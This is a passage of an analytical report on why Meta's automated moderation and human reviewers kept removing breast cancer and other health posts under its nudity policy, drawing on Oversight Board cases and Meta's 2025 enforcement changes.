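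The image-based health classifier might have failed on the video for a different reason. A model trained mostly on photographs may not recognise a drawn breast in a medical animation, and a video has to be broken into frames before an image model can process it. But an animation should also have been less likely to break the rule, because the policy quoted by the Oversight Board prohibited "imagery of real nude adults". Meta also restricted some digital images, so being a drawing did not guarantee that the image was allowed, but a reviewer would have had two good reasons to leave the video up, its medical content and the fact that the breast was drawn.

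Whether a classifier fix could have helped depends on how the removal happened, and the Board wrote that it was unclear why Meta had acted after nine years. Meta's software may have rescanned old posts. In the eating disorder case, it flagged one post more than two years after the user shared it, so Meta does sometimes scan or rescan old content. The software might also have matched the video to a copy that a reviewer had wrongly rejected, or a user might have reported it. If a reviewer removed the video after a report, better text recognition would have made no difference unless the software could also flag the post to the reviewer as health-related.

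The case is therefore weak evidence against the Instagram changes themselves, but better evidence that Meta had not fixed the problem across its platforms, because it still removed a video whose caption was explicitly about breast cancer.

### Other health posts that Meta removed

The ovulation posts offer a test of the changes because they appeared in the same weeks that Meta was measuring them. On 7 March 2023 an Instagram user posted a video about recognising ovulation, with a detailed Spanish caption, and more than 25,000 people viewed it. On 15 March a Facebook user shared a photograph of four types of cervical mucus, with an English description over each, in a group for women with reproductive health conditions. According to the Oversight Board, Meta's automated systems had flagged each post once. Meta removed both under the nudity policy because vaginal secretions can be a by-product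 of sexual activity, then admitted that the exception for medical and health contexts applied.

Software that looked for words about breast cancer would not be expected to protect either post. A model that recognized health contexts in general might have, but Facebook had described its second model as identifying nudity in health contexts, and the mucus photograph and the video did not depend on nudity. The improvements may have worked as intended and still been too narrow for these cases. The Board did not record whether software or reviewers removed the posts.

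A case from the United Kingdom was closer to what the second model was supposed to detect. In April 2019 a Facebook user posted four infographics on how to check for testicular cancer, with drawings and written instructions. Meta removed them five years later and restored them after the Board asked about the post. In *Testicular Cancer Self-Check Infographics*, the Oversight Board again could not explain why Meta had acted so late. The Spanish user had complained that Meta would have left her video up if it had shown male breasts. She may be right about breasts, but Meta has also removed men's health guidance that showed genitals.

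The 15 breast cancer posts from Pink October 2024 are the strongest evidence that the problem continued. Nine were on Instagram, where Meta's improvements had by then been in place for more than three years. Many contained text that a keyword system should detect. According to the Oversight Board, the posts of mastectomy scars had hashtags such as #breastcancer and #mastectomy, and the personal accounts had hashtags for Pink October.

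The Board's decision does not record how the posts came to be removed. The software may have missed these words, or given them too little weight, and removed the posts itself. It may also have worked as Meta intended and sent the posts to reviewers, who then removed them. In that case, each post would have counted as a success in Meta's figures, because the software sent it to a person instead of removing it. The figures would not show that the users still lost their posts, so Meta needs to publish what its reviewers decided.

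The fifteen selected posts show that Meta's changes don't reliably protect posts with an obvious breast cancer context, but they can't show whether errors had become more or less common since 2020.

### Automated enforcement since January 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would focus its automated systems on illegal and high-severity violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and usually wait for a user's report before acting on less serious ones. It would also require greater confidence before its software removed a post. These changes could keep more breast cancer guides online even if the classifier were no better at recognising them.

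It isn't clear how far this applied to adult nudity. Meta still automated 92% of Instagram's nudity removals in the EU in the first half of 2025. Social Media Today reported a 7% fall in Meta's proactive detection of hateful conduct in early 2025, but that concerns a different rule and doesn't show what happened to breast cancer posts.

Meta also tried to reduce reviewers' mistakes. *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) describes further investment in Dynamic Multi-Review, a system that can give a post more than one review. This could address a weakness of the 2021 changes, which save a post only if the reviewer judges it correctly. If each reviewer wrongly removes 5% of permitted posts, and a majority of three independent reviewers decides, the error rate falls to about 0.7%. The benefit would be much smaller if all three misunderstood the health exception in the same way.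 The report mentions activism and journalism as subjects for Meta's most specialised reviewers, but not health.

Another measure reduced the penalties that follow a removal. In three months of early 2025, more than 730,000 Instagram users were eligible to clear a strike (a mark against an account) for a first, non-severe violation by completing a short course on the rules. Of those who started the course, 85% finished and had their account restrictions lifted. This helps users who broke a rule, but a user who had posted a permitted breast cancer guide would have to take a course on a rule they hadn't broken, and completing it would not restore the post.

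Meta may also come to rely less on human reviewers. Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm whose blog is a weak source on Meta's internal plans, described a shift towards AI enforcement, with fewer outside contractors and human review for the most serious decisions. If that is accurate, it affects the 2021 changes, which protect breast cancer posts by sending them to human reviewers. An adult nudity decision about a cancer leaflet is unlikely to be among the most serious, so Meta would need software that can apply the health exception itself, which its classifier could not do in October 2020.
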